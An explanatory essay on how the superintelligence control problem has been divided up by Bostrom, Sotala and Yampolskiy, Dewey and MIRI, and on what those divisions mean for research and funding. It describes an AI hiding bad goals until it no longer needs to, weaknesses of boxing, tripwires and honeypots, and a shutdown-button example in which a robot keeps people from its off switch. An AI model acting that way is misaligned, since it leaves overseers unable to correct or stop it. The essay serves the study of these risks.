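# How researchers have divided the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, and what those divisions do to funding and research

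## What is the superintelligence control problem, and how were responses to it first sorted?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in most domains. The superintelligence control problem is how to understand and manage the risk that people lose control of such a system. Since about 2012, researchers have repeatedly broken this problem into parts and argued about which should come first. Funders and newcomers consult lists of these parts, so the choice of parts may affect which work gets done.

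Definitions of superintelligence have mostly been informal, as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) noted in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of a machine that could outdo the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Both descriptions require breadth, so a program that only beats everyone at chess satisfies neither. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought even an AGI no cleverer than a person could be dangerous, because it could copy itself in large numbers and the copies might coordinate better than people do.

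The definition of the control problem used here comes from Daniel Dewey, a researcher whose essay Conn (2015) excerpted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, under the title *The Superintelligence Control Problem*. Dewey reasoned that human brains are probably far from the limits of physics and computation, so continued research should eventually produce systems far more capable than people. Such a system would look for effective plans for whatever task it had, and many tasks go better with more physical resources. If it had much more power than people and had not been built to respect human values, it could leave people with almost nothing, even without malice. Dewey left out the dangers that an oppressive government might use a superintelligence for violence and that the shift to a superintelligent economy might go badly, because he thought these were more like the risks AI poses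 in general, such as autonomous weapons and unemployment.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Successful alignment would remove much of the control problem, but some responses to the control problem, such as sealing an untrustworthy system in a room, do nothing for alignment. The control problem is also broader than AI control, a research area named in the 2020s that studies how to limit the harm an AI could do even if it isn't aligned.

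### Four kinds of document

Writers on the subject have produced several kinds of list, which readers can confuse. A research agenda is a set of questions that its author argues people should work on, often in a stated order. Dewey's essay is an example, with three areas: technical foresight, strategy and system design. A taxonomy divides a field into named categories by some principle and need not recommend anything. Bostrom's 2014 split between limiting an AI's abilities and choosing its motives is an example. A literature survey collects and organizes what other people have written, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's does. A request for proposals is a funder's public call for applications, usually with a list of topics. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, issued one for technical safety research in 2025.

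These documents can fail in different ways. An agenda may be wrong about what is urgent. A taxonomy may have gaps or overlapping categories. A survey can miss literature, and it can only cover ideas that are already in writing. A funding call can omit a topic and so discourage good applicants from proposing it. Many documents also serve more than one purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy built a taxonomy to organise their survey, then ended with a list of the proposals they favoured, which is somewhat like an agenda.

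### Five ways to divide the field

Dewey divided research on the control problem by whether researchers ask what superintelligent systems will be like, how society should prepare for them, or how engineers should build them.

One can also divide the problem by type of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, distinguished technical failure from philosophical failure. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders get what they set out to build, but it was the wrong thing to build. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who borrowed the distinction, admitted that the two are not always easy to tell apart in practice.

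Division by type of solution groups remedies that work in similar ways. Division by stage groups them by when they apply in a system's life, from design through testing to use. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, comes close to this with its headings for risk assessment, development and control. Finally, researchers can sort the work by whether a developer, a government or an international body must act.

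The choice among these schemes matters because a student or funder looking for the important work would come away with a different answer from each. For example, one team might build "honeypots", tempting resources that an AI system has orders not to touch, to see whether it reaches for them. Another might design an AI inspector that can enter a rival country's laboratories and report only treaty violations, so that no state secrets leak. If projects are sorted by type of solution, with the AI as the thing to be controlled, the honeypot is a detail of one method among several, and the inspector has no obvious place because it restrains governments. Sorting by who must act makes the inspector central to the work of governments and the honeypot one of many tasks for developers. Sorting by the AI's life stage makes testing its own category, with the honeypot as a leading example, but the inspector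 again fits badly because a treaty bears on every stage.

### Bostrom's division: abilities and motives

The first influential classifications sorted proposed responses rather than research questions. The better known is in chapter 9 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in July 2014.

Bostrom treated control as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term when someone who hires another person cannot be sure that the employee will act as the employer wishes. According to *Superintelligence 13*, notes from December 2014 for an online reading group on his book, Bostrom saw two such problems in any AI project. The sponsor has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, which is an old problem. The developers then have to get the AI to do what they want. The usual remedy, watching how the agent behaves, is unreliable with an AI because a capable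 system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it no longer needs to.

That left capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The legal philosopher John Danaher explained in a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that developers would need to have methods from at least one of these families in place before the system became superintelligent. Afterwards, the system might have a decisive advantage over humans, and it could be too late to constrain it.

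Bostrom named four methods of capability control:

- Boxing keeps interaction between the AI and the outside world to a minimum. The AI must interact with the world somehow to be of any use, though, and small channels are hard to close.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own interest. Developers might pay it in cryptographic rewards that it could not simply award to itself, or discount future rewards so steeply that a long plot would not be worth the risk of detection. An odder variant, anthropic capture, relies on the AI suspecting that it lives in a simulation and trying to please whoever runs it.
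- Stunting restricts the AI's faculties or the information it receives. Here the trouble is one of degree: an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a great deal from very little data.
- Tripwires are tests that the AI does not know about. If its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing crosses a set boundary, the developers shut it down. Honeypots belong here.

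The four methods of motivation selection range from writing the values down to inheriting them. Direct specification means working out what people value and programming it in. The most famous example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher showed how such laws go wrong. A robot that may not allow any human to come to harm might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. One could refine the definition of harm to rule out comas, but further exceptions would turn up, as they do for people who draft laws. Danaher also argued more generally that every known moral rule has counterexamples, cases where following it has dreadful results. People recoil from those cases because of shared intuitions, which a machine might lack.

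Domesticity gives the AI goals that confine it to a small sphere of activity. The standard example is an "oracle", whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. Bostrom thought it might be feasible to specify how a superintelligence should behave in one narrow setting, even if nobody could do so for every setting. Danaher objected that correct answers may take enormous resources to produce, so an oracle could still have reason to seize them. The AI's concept of a small impact would also have to match ours, which he called a significant engineering challenge.

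With indirect normativity, the designers give the AI a procedure for working out the values people would endorse after long and careful thought, rather than specifying those values themselves. This leaves most of the intellectual work to the AI, but a slightly wrong procedure could be devastating. Augmentation starts with something whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human brain, and makes it more intelligent, so nobody has to design its motives. Any flaw in the starting mind might grow with its intelligence. Augmentation is the only option if superintelligence comes through enhanced brains, and it is unavailable if superintelligence comes through software written from scratch.

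Bostrom meant these eight methods to be combined. *Superintelligence 14*, from the reading group, reports his conclusion that a project should look for the set of methods that suits its situation, not for a single best method. An oracle, for example, could be boxed in and also have no wish to leave. The division was therefore meant for an imagined team about to build a superintelligence, and it works fairly well as a checklist for that team.

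The division into capability control and motivation selection is less tidy as a classification. Members of the reading group noticed that one can alter what an agent does in at least three ways, by changing its goal, its ability to work out what serves the goal, or the world so that different actions serve it. Incentive methods are of the last kind, yet they are classed as capability control although they need not reduce any capability. The four kinds of motivation selection also seem to overlap, since a domestic AI still needs someone to specify its small goals, which makes domesticity look like an easier case of direct specification. Another reader was therefore too generous in praising the four kinds as mutually exclusive and, with one addition for combinations, complete. The same reader made the better point that a complete list can still be a poor source of ideas, and suggested dividing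 the methods again by whether designers program the means or the ends, hoping that new headings would lead people to new methods.

A more serious objection came from one commenter, a political scientist, who said the discussion was full of "we" and "us", as if all designers were careful and on the same side. Rival states and competing agencies within a single state would not behave like that. The organiser made a related point about boxing, stunting and tripwires, which seem to stall a superintelligence without providing a way to use it fully. A careful team's restrained AI may therefore lose out to a careless team's unrestrained one. On that view, capability control is like slowing research down, in that it helps while people look for something better. The organiser also replied to this point, saying that a restrained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least useful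 enough to help reach a more stable situation. Nobody had evidence to settle this in 2014. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom discussed competition and the order in which technologies arrive, but his eight headings cover neither.

The headings also don't include research questions. Someone persuaded that boxing is worth having would still not know whether to study cryptography, computer hardware or how clever prisoners persuade their guards. The reading group's organiser had to add questions that a person could start work on at the end of each week's notes. These included whether anyone could construct a cryptographic box for an untrusted system, how well steep discounting would work as an incentive, and which ways of making an AI care about only a small part of the world are most promising.

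### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey: society, outside restraints and inner design

Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote for different readers, aiming to provide "a map of the field to newcomers and veterans alike". Their 2013 technical report, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, came out a year before Bostrom's book, and in a footnote to the journal version they explain that they had no time to take the book properly into account. The report has more than 250 references, according to its announcement on the forum LessWrong.

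Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted this literature into three categories. Societal proposals concern what people and institutions at large should do. External constraints are restrictions imposed on an AGI from outside. Internal constraints are features of the AGI's design, especially its motives.

Only the societal heading has no counterpart in Bostrom's eight methods. It covers proposals to do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or give up the technology. Including "do nothing" was sensible in a survey of responses, because many respected scientists held that view. Sotala and Yampolskiy reduced the case for it to four possible grounds: AGI is very remote, it poses no major risk, nobody can do useful work on it yet, or it would not matter if machines destroyed humanity. They argued that one would need to be confident of at least one of these to ignore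 the subject, and that the record of expert predictions did not support confidence that AGI was either near or far away.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also considered proposals to integrate AGIs into society. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people worry less about AGIs' values and more about whether they obey the law. If humans and AGIs both gain from a legal order that protects property, humans might live on their accumulated wealth as pensioners do. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that trade does not protect a party whose labour is worth less than its upkeep. Their example was Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 as the internal combustion engine spread. The horses could still have been employed at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Laws might still protect humans if someone enforced them,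 but people could not police far more capable machines for long, so the enforcers would have to be AGIs with reliable values. Because integration therefore depended on success with internal constraints, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it better to concentrate on safe design for the time being.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also found weaknesses in external constraints, which they divided into confinement and enforcement. Confinement included asking the AGI only questions that a human could in principle answer unaided, keeping it in a virtual world, resetting its memory, and running checks such as honeypots. Enforcement included schemes in which AGIs watch other AGIs. They reported a consensus that external constraints might help temporarily with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. The enforcement schemes also required the watching AGIs to have good values,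 so they concluded that these schemes were really variants of internal design.

The internal heading covers the most proposals. They are oracles, programming an ethical theory from the top down, growing morality from the bottom up through evolution or training, a temporary guardian called an AGI Nanny, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has some property), and "motivational weaknesses" that make a system easier to restrain. For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, oracles and motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they preferred value learning, in which an AI infers what people want, with human-like architectures as a less reliable but possibly easier alternative. They thought formal verification would be important whichever of these succeeded. They rejected giving up the technology because they knew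 of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had abandoned for good.

Some ideas fall into different families in this scheme and Bostrom's, and each placement is reasonable given what the researchers wanted to know. Bostrom classes steep discounting of future rewards as capability control, while Sotala and Yampolskiy class it as an internal constraint. Bostrom treats running a human mind on a computer as a way to obtain ready-made motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy group it with the societal proposals because they saw uploaded people as a population that might keep pace with AGIs for a while.

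The survey served its stated purpose well, since a newcomer could learn in one sitting what people had suggested and what was wrong with each suggestion. But it gave topics roughly the same weight as the literature of its day, and some of that weighting now looks wrong. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, get a brief discussion in the entry on human-like AGI, one of four bottom-up approaches. Sotala and Yampolskiy also judged reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, unworkable as a route to safe AGI, and AI companies now use it heavily. Their objection may still be right, since it concerned a system powerful enough to take control of its own rewards. But a student who chose a topic from the survey in 2014 would have had little reason to begin with the technology that turned out to matter most.

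Sotala and Yampolskiy offered more guidance on what to do next than Bostrom's headings did. They suggested cheap, ready-made confinement software for teams that had not planned for safety, and they recommended studies of the roots of human morals and computational models of ethical reasoning. But these suggestions are scattered through their survey in no particular order, with no account of what a finished answer would look like. For example, they carefully listed the obstacles to value learning, their first choice for the long term: people's desires change over time, several competing systems in the brain seem to produce them, and people also have desires about their desires, like the addict who wishes not to want the drug. Researchers cannot tell from the survey which of these obstacles to work on first.

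## Why did Daniel Dewey split the research into foresight, strategy and system design?

Dewey (2015) wrote *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* as an introduction to the field, with students in mind. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, published the essay on 20 October 2015. Bostrom, Sotala and Yampolskiy had already sorted remedies into categories, but a student who read them could learn what was wrong with boxing without learning what to study next.

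Dewey wrote in a post announcing the essay that the split had helped him understand the research, plan it, explain it to others and see where a particular idea fitted in. He distinguished the areas by the questions researchers were "ultimately trying to answer" and by how the answers would reduce risk. The list was provisional, as he saw three useful areas "for the moment".

### The three areas

Technical foresight is the study of what properties superintelligent systems are likely to have. Dewey (2014) had already listed several questions of this kind in his slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, such as how well a system could reason and plan with a given amount of resources, and why systems with very different tasks might all end up seeking resources and protecting themselves. Engineers could use the answers to decide which dangers to design against, and advocates could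 use them to explain the risk to people who could fund research or change policy, though the answers alone would not make any machine safer. Dewey also hoped that careful foresight work would attract people with high standards of rigour, especially if researchers in the area settled on good methods.

Strategy is the study of how society can best reduce the risk of losing control. Dewey thought the answer was still unclear. An AI-generated abstract of his essay divides this area into strategic planning, the development of responses, and strategy for particular domains, though this is weak evidence of how he arranged the topic himself. With a good strategy, governments, companies and funders would know what to do. Dewey thought it would also draw in people who saw no effective way to reduce the danger and so put their time and money elsewhere.

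System design is the study of how engineers can build reliable superintelligent systems or contain systems that might be superintelligent. It reduces risk most directly, because some strategies are impossible without the technology. For instance, a plan to have a trustworthy AI protect people from untrustworthy ones requires someone to build the trustworthy AI. Dewey reported that this area had already attracted people and resources.

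Recruitment is therefore part of Dewey's case for all three areas, which is unusual in a classification of research. He was partly asking which questions would make the field grow. Two years later he was in charge of AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, and in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) he described growing the field as the organisation's basic plan. By then, only some of his 2015 hopes for recruitment had been met. University machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills for technical work, so a funder could pay professors and their students to start. He could find no natural academic home for strategy, and the importance of its questions was evidently not enough to attract researchers. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field".

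### How the areas inform one another

Dewey expected each area to affect what researchers in the others worked on. Findings in foresight would determine what strategy and system design need to achieve and which options they have. If researchers showed, say, that an AI could go from human level to superintelligence within days, strategists would have to drop any plan that relies on governments reacting partway through, and engineers would need safeguards that work the first time. Strategists can show which questions in foresight and design are worth answering. If they conclude that many hurried projects will exist at once, engineers should look for safety methods that take little enough time and effort for such projects to adopt. Engineers can show policymakers what is feasible, so that they don't require a form of containment nobody can build.

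In his summary, Dewey described five of the six possible links between the areas, leaving out the one from system design back to foresight. In 2015 there was little to say about that link, because no existing system resembled the ones he had in mind. It is now arguably the most important, because researchers learn much of what they know about advanced AI by building and testing systems. For example, a team that builds a test for whether a model deceives its overseers is working on system design, but the results are also evidence about what later models will be like.

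### The slides of May 2014

Seventeen months before the essay, Dewey had sorted the options differently, in slides that started from an accident scenario. An AI system improves itself quickly and repeatedly until it is superintelligent, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Its users then make a mistake in what they ask it to do, which Dewey called "accidental misuse". To carry out its task, the system builds infrastructure and neutralises threats across the world. One use might go well, but over many uses a catastrophe becomes likely.

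Dewey then gave two options. The first was to plan a complete solution, such as safety engineering that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or regulation of certain kinds of AI. He also listed radical measures, including extreme surveillance and a deliberate intelligence explosion under humane values. He thought a complete solution was probably too hard to plan and carry out, because people did not yet know enough. The second option was to make gradual improvements by helping the people who would eventually face the danger. How well they coped would depend on their knowledge of the risks, their ability to coordinate, and their technical knowledge of safety.

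Those conditions closely match Dewey's three areas from 2015. Foresight makes future people better informed, strategy helps them coordinate, and system design gives them technical knowledge. Dewey probably settled on these areas because each supplies something that future decision-makers would otherwise lack.

In 2014, though, Dewey did not yet treat the three as equals. He described the work as mostly scientific, with "a dash" of risk-management policy. His five research topics were intelligence explosion, powerful inference and planning, convergent instrumental goals (aims such as self-preservation that help with almost any task), global side-effects, and control. These topics roughly follow the steps of the accident, and none of them is about coordination between people. They also mix questions that he later separated. Under instrumental goals, for example, he asked both how such goals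 arise and whether anyone could mitigate or avoid them. The 2015 division puts the first question under foresight and the second under system design.

Another of Dewey's papers, *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), suggests why strategy grew from a small policy component into an area of its own. It considers a future in which every AI development project carries some risk of a sudden and fatal jump to superintelligence. If each project carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative risk of 1%, the chance of survival falls to about half after 69 projects and to about 5% after 300. Halving the risk per project would only roughly double the number of projects it takes to reach the same chance of survival, so someone has to end the period of risk altogether.

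Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the existential risk from a fast takeoff: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a project that uses powerful AI to gain control of the situation, or some other decisive technological advantage. Any of these would have to work even if governments intervened, for example through nationalisation or regulation. It would also have to deal with projects that were unable or unwilling to implement a robust solution to the control problem, since better system design doesn't help if a project ignores it.

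The calculation depends on the risk per project staying above some minimum. If each project carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1%, the total risk would stay below 2% however many projects followed. Developers might achieve something like that by sharing what they learn about safety. But careless developers would have to learn it too, and getting them to do so is again a matter of strategy.

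### What Dewey left out

Dewey's three areas cover only the loss of control over AI, not oppressive governments or the economic transition. He thought both dangers were worth studying, and he was tentative about setting them aside. In the passage that Conn excerpted, he wrote only that they seemed "superficially" to belong with the problems of AI in general. People who already study weapons or labour markets could presumably take them on.

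The exclusion makes foresight and system design simpler. An engineer who finds a way to keep a superintelligence under its operator's control has solved the engineering problem, whoever the operator is. The exclusion works less well for strategy. Suppose governments agreed to put all advanced AI into a single international project. This would reduce the chances of an accident but give whoever ran the project enormous power. A strategist who considered only accidents would overlook the danger of concentrating power in this way.

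Dewey had dropped the exclusion by his 2017 talk, which divided the field into strategic risks, which come from how governments and companies react to advanced AI, and misalignment risks, which come from systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. He counted misuse as a strategic risk, such as when a government or company gains a large advantage and uses it against most people's interests. He also said that racing makes accidents more likely, because a developer that spends time and money on safety has less to spend on the race. A government that fears what a rival would do with superintelligence may race to get there first and make a loss of control more likely, so the two dangers are less separate than they looked in 2015.

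### Placing four pieces of research

Research from the period by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, largely fits Dewey's category of technical foresight. The group had estimated the brain's computing performance in "traversed edges per second", a benchmark for supercomputers, to judge when hardware could match the brain, given the right software. According to Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program*, the group was also collecting cases of abrupt technological progress to help estimate whether AI might advance in sudden jumps. It picked topics that might guide policy, so its motive was partly strategic, but its questions were about the technology. The fit is slightly loose because Dewey defined foresight by the properties of superintelligent systems, and the date when such systems arrive is hardly one of their properties.

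Dewey's own paper on ending the period of risk clearly belongs under strategy. MIRI's technical agenda belongs under system design. It includes a search for an agent architecture that would reliably pursue its objectives even in situations that its programmers never imagined. (Dewey criticised this line of work in 2017.)

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a paper on containment, is harder to place. It applies Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people. If someone added a harmful step to the end of a harmless program, that step would run only if the original program finished, so the checker's answer would show whether it ever does. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so no checker can be right about every program.

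This result rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers could in principle get around it by running only programs they can prove safe. They have already proved simpler properties of some programs. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that has been mathematically checked against its specification.

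The containment result fits under foresight because it is a claim about what anyone can know in advance about a superintelligent program, and under system design because it limits which kinds of box could work. This overlap is harmless for a student, but it would matter to someone counting the papers or the money in each area, because the totals would depend on where they put work like this.

### If superintelligence comes early

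Dewey wrote in 2015 that AI research was at least a few decades from superintelligence. He had taken an even longer view in his 2014 slides, where he compared the field with climate science and noted that the process might take tens to hundreds of years. From that comparison he drew the lessons that part-time academic work can be critical early in a field's life and that simplistic models have lasting value. By 2017 he was less relaxed about timing and put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, at more than 10% by 2036.

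Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be superintelligence by most definitions. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Many people are still sceptical, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers them in a section of his round-up, *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and even that is only fifteen years after Dewey's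 essay.

The three questions make sense whenever superintelligent AI arrives, because people would still need to know what the systems will be like, what society should do and how to build them. The arrival date affects how the answers could reduce risk, in a different way for each area.

Foresight loses the most value when time is short, because most of the benefits Dewey claimed for it come slowly. Researchers have to develop methods, publish results and persuade people who control money or policy. If only a year or two remains, foresight helps mainly when researchers measure existing systems and report within months. The evaluator METR did something like this in 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current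 acceleration. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts largely because of that estimate.

Strategy becomes more urgent, but strategists have fewer options because governments can take years to negotiate a treaty. Measures that governments or the companies could adopt at once look better. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause is a strategic measure, and its main purpose would be to give researchers more time for system design.

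Dewey argued for system design partly because he thought practical knowledge could be especially valuable if superintelligence came surprisingly soon. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that its builders would have to use whatever methods already existed.

Dewey's long horizon mattered most for recruitment. A student who took up the subject after reading the essay in 2015 could have done a decade of research by now, but one who starts a doctorate today would probably finish after the dates in these forecasts. Dewey argued in 2017 that getting doctoral students to work on the problem was among the best preparations even for short timelines, because they already had many of the necessary skills. That argument was reasonable with twenty years to prepare, but it is much weaker with one or two.

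### Reception and later names

The essay had a quiet reception. Dewey posted it on a forum for researchers already working on the problem, asked for comments on its content and format, and offered to take it down if it was off topic. A similar post for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, drew no comments. *MIRI November Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) listed a link to the essay without discussing it. The Future of Life Institute published its excerpt of the essay later that month.

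Other people were dividing the field in similar ways at the time, so it is hard to credit Dewey's essay with later versions of the split. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, to which Dewey and many others contributed, has separate parts for forecasting and policy alongside its technical questions. Long-term computer science questions fill twelve pages, and forecasting fills four. That winter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December Newsletter Is Live*, a new Oxford and Cambridge centre advertised three research posts, one for machine learning and the control problem, one for policy and the governance of emerging technology, and one for general AI strategy. The last two would both fall under strategy in Dewey's scheme, and there was no separate post for foresight.

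The names changed over the next decade. System design is now mostly called alignment or technical AI safety, although some of the older language survives. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, has a heading for the "AGI and ASI control problem" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). One topic under it is scalable oversight, which includes ways for less capable systems to supervise more capable ones.

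The political scientist Allan Dafoe called strategy "AI grand strategy" in a 2017 talk, and then "AI governance" in the agenda he wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Technical foresight has no single successor. Forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues study when superintelligence will arrive, while other researchers run evaluations, which test what existing AI systems can do or tend to do.

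## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute begin with mathematical theories of agents?

A year before Dewey named system design as an area of research, MIRI had divided much of it into topics. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed six topics that they thought researchers could make progress on immediately. Most of these concern how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, and none depends on an existing AI system. Work of this kind became known as agent foundations, after the title of a revised version of the paper.

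Soares and Fallenstein started from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to get the agent to help its programmers correct it, because the first version will contain mistakes. Solving only one of these could still lead to disaster, since a system that reliably pursues a bad goal may be more dangerous than one that keeps breaking down.

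Four of the six topics belong to the first challenge, which Soares and Fallenstein called highly reliable agent design. The other two challenges have one topic each. Reliability got the most space because it offered the most questions people could already work on, so the space given to each challenge doesn't show which is the most dangerous.

### The case for theory

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the danger with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm found a design that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. A superintelligence would have many more such tricks available, so Soares and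 Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing could not justify trusting it. Its builders would also need to know exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why its design should solve that problem. The first is a theoretical question that people could study in 2014, but the second can't be answered until someone has a design.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used computer chess as its model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the idea Poe lacked, a program that searches a branching tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the search knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Yudkowsky turned this into a test in a 2016 talk, published as an abridged transcript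 in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. If you wouldn't know how to write a program even with an arbitrarily powerful computer, you are confused about the problem itself, and faster hardware won't help.

The chess story shows that theory can be very useful, but not that it has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them, but they argued that this order is unacceptable when mistakes could kill people. They may well be right about what developers ought to do, but their agenda contained no plan for making developers wait for the theory.

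### What each topic is about

Research on realistic world models concerns how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction covers a simpler case, in which a predictor receives one bit at a time from a separate environment. The predictor considers every computable environment that could have produced those bits and favours the simple ones. A robot that reasoned this way would have no natural way to represent the possibility that someone might melt its computer, because the theory puts the computer outside the world.

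A related difficulty is specifying the agent's goal. Suppose programmers want an agent to make diamonds and define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a model based on quantum physics, it needs a way to identify atoms in the new model. The programmers could define the goal by sensor readings instead, but the agent might then do best by seizing control of its sensors.

The second topic was decision theory. The rule that an agent should take the action with the best consequences is easy to state but hard to apply to a deterministic program, because the program only ever takes one action and it is unclear what "would have happened" if it had taken another. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A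 program that uses standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so it betrays. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was a mistake, because the copy will do whatever the program does. It is harder to say what the program should do if its opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches its choices only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. If a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, someone with the complete design may still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. An AI predicting what a long program will do faces the same problem. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

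Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a more intelligent successor cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs more general reasons for trust, such as that the successor reasons the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound. But an agent that relies on formal proof cannot certify a successor that uses the same proof system, because Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

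The topic of error tolerance mainly concerns correction. Yudkowsky's example in the talk is a robot that fills a cauldron and has a suspend button. Suppose it scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for shutting down safely if somebody has. The robot then has reason to get the button pressed if shutting down is the easier way to score, and to keep people away from the button if filling the cauldron is easier.

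One proposed fix makes the robot indifferent between doing its ordinary task and shutting down. It adds θ = N − S to the robot's score for shutting down, where N is the best expected score from the ordinary task and S is the best expected score from shutting down. If N is 0.90 and S is 0.99, then θ is −0.09 and both outcomes are worth 0.90. If the robot disconnects the button, S falls to 0.10, but θ rises to 0.80 and the adjusted score for shutting down is still 0.90. The robot loses nothing by disconnecting the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. Yudkowsky described further attempts that failed in other ways and called the problem open.

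The last topic is value learning. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, but programmers might train a system on examples, much as they train one to recognise cats. However, a system trained on scenes of happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted methods that would let a system notice what its examples leave undecided and ask about it. They added that a system clever enough to work out what its designers meant would not necessarily care, just as people use contraceptives even though they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

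### Four criteria for choosing topics

In the revised version of *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave four criteria for choosing a topic: it should be tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and impossible to delegate safely to a later AI.

Soares and Fallenstein called a topic tractable if it contained concrete open problems on which people could make progress immediately. MIRI did make progress on logical uncertainty within two years, so the judgement was at least partly correct. But choosing topics by tractability favours questions that mathematicians already know how to state, and a vaguer problem can matter more. Soares and Fallenstein called value learning "vital" but made it just one of their six topics. They accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, as any work done in advance might, and thought it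 wiser to start than to leave all the theory to the last minute. This is a good argument for starting early, but it gives weaker support for starting with these topics.

Uncrowded topics are those that few people study and that ordinary AI research might never settle. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because an active community already worked on it. Almost everything specific to superintelligence was uncrowded then. According to an early survey, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. However, experts may avoid a topic because they don't think it is promising, so this criterion cannot distinguish a neglected opportunity from a dead end.

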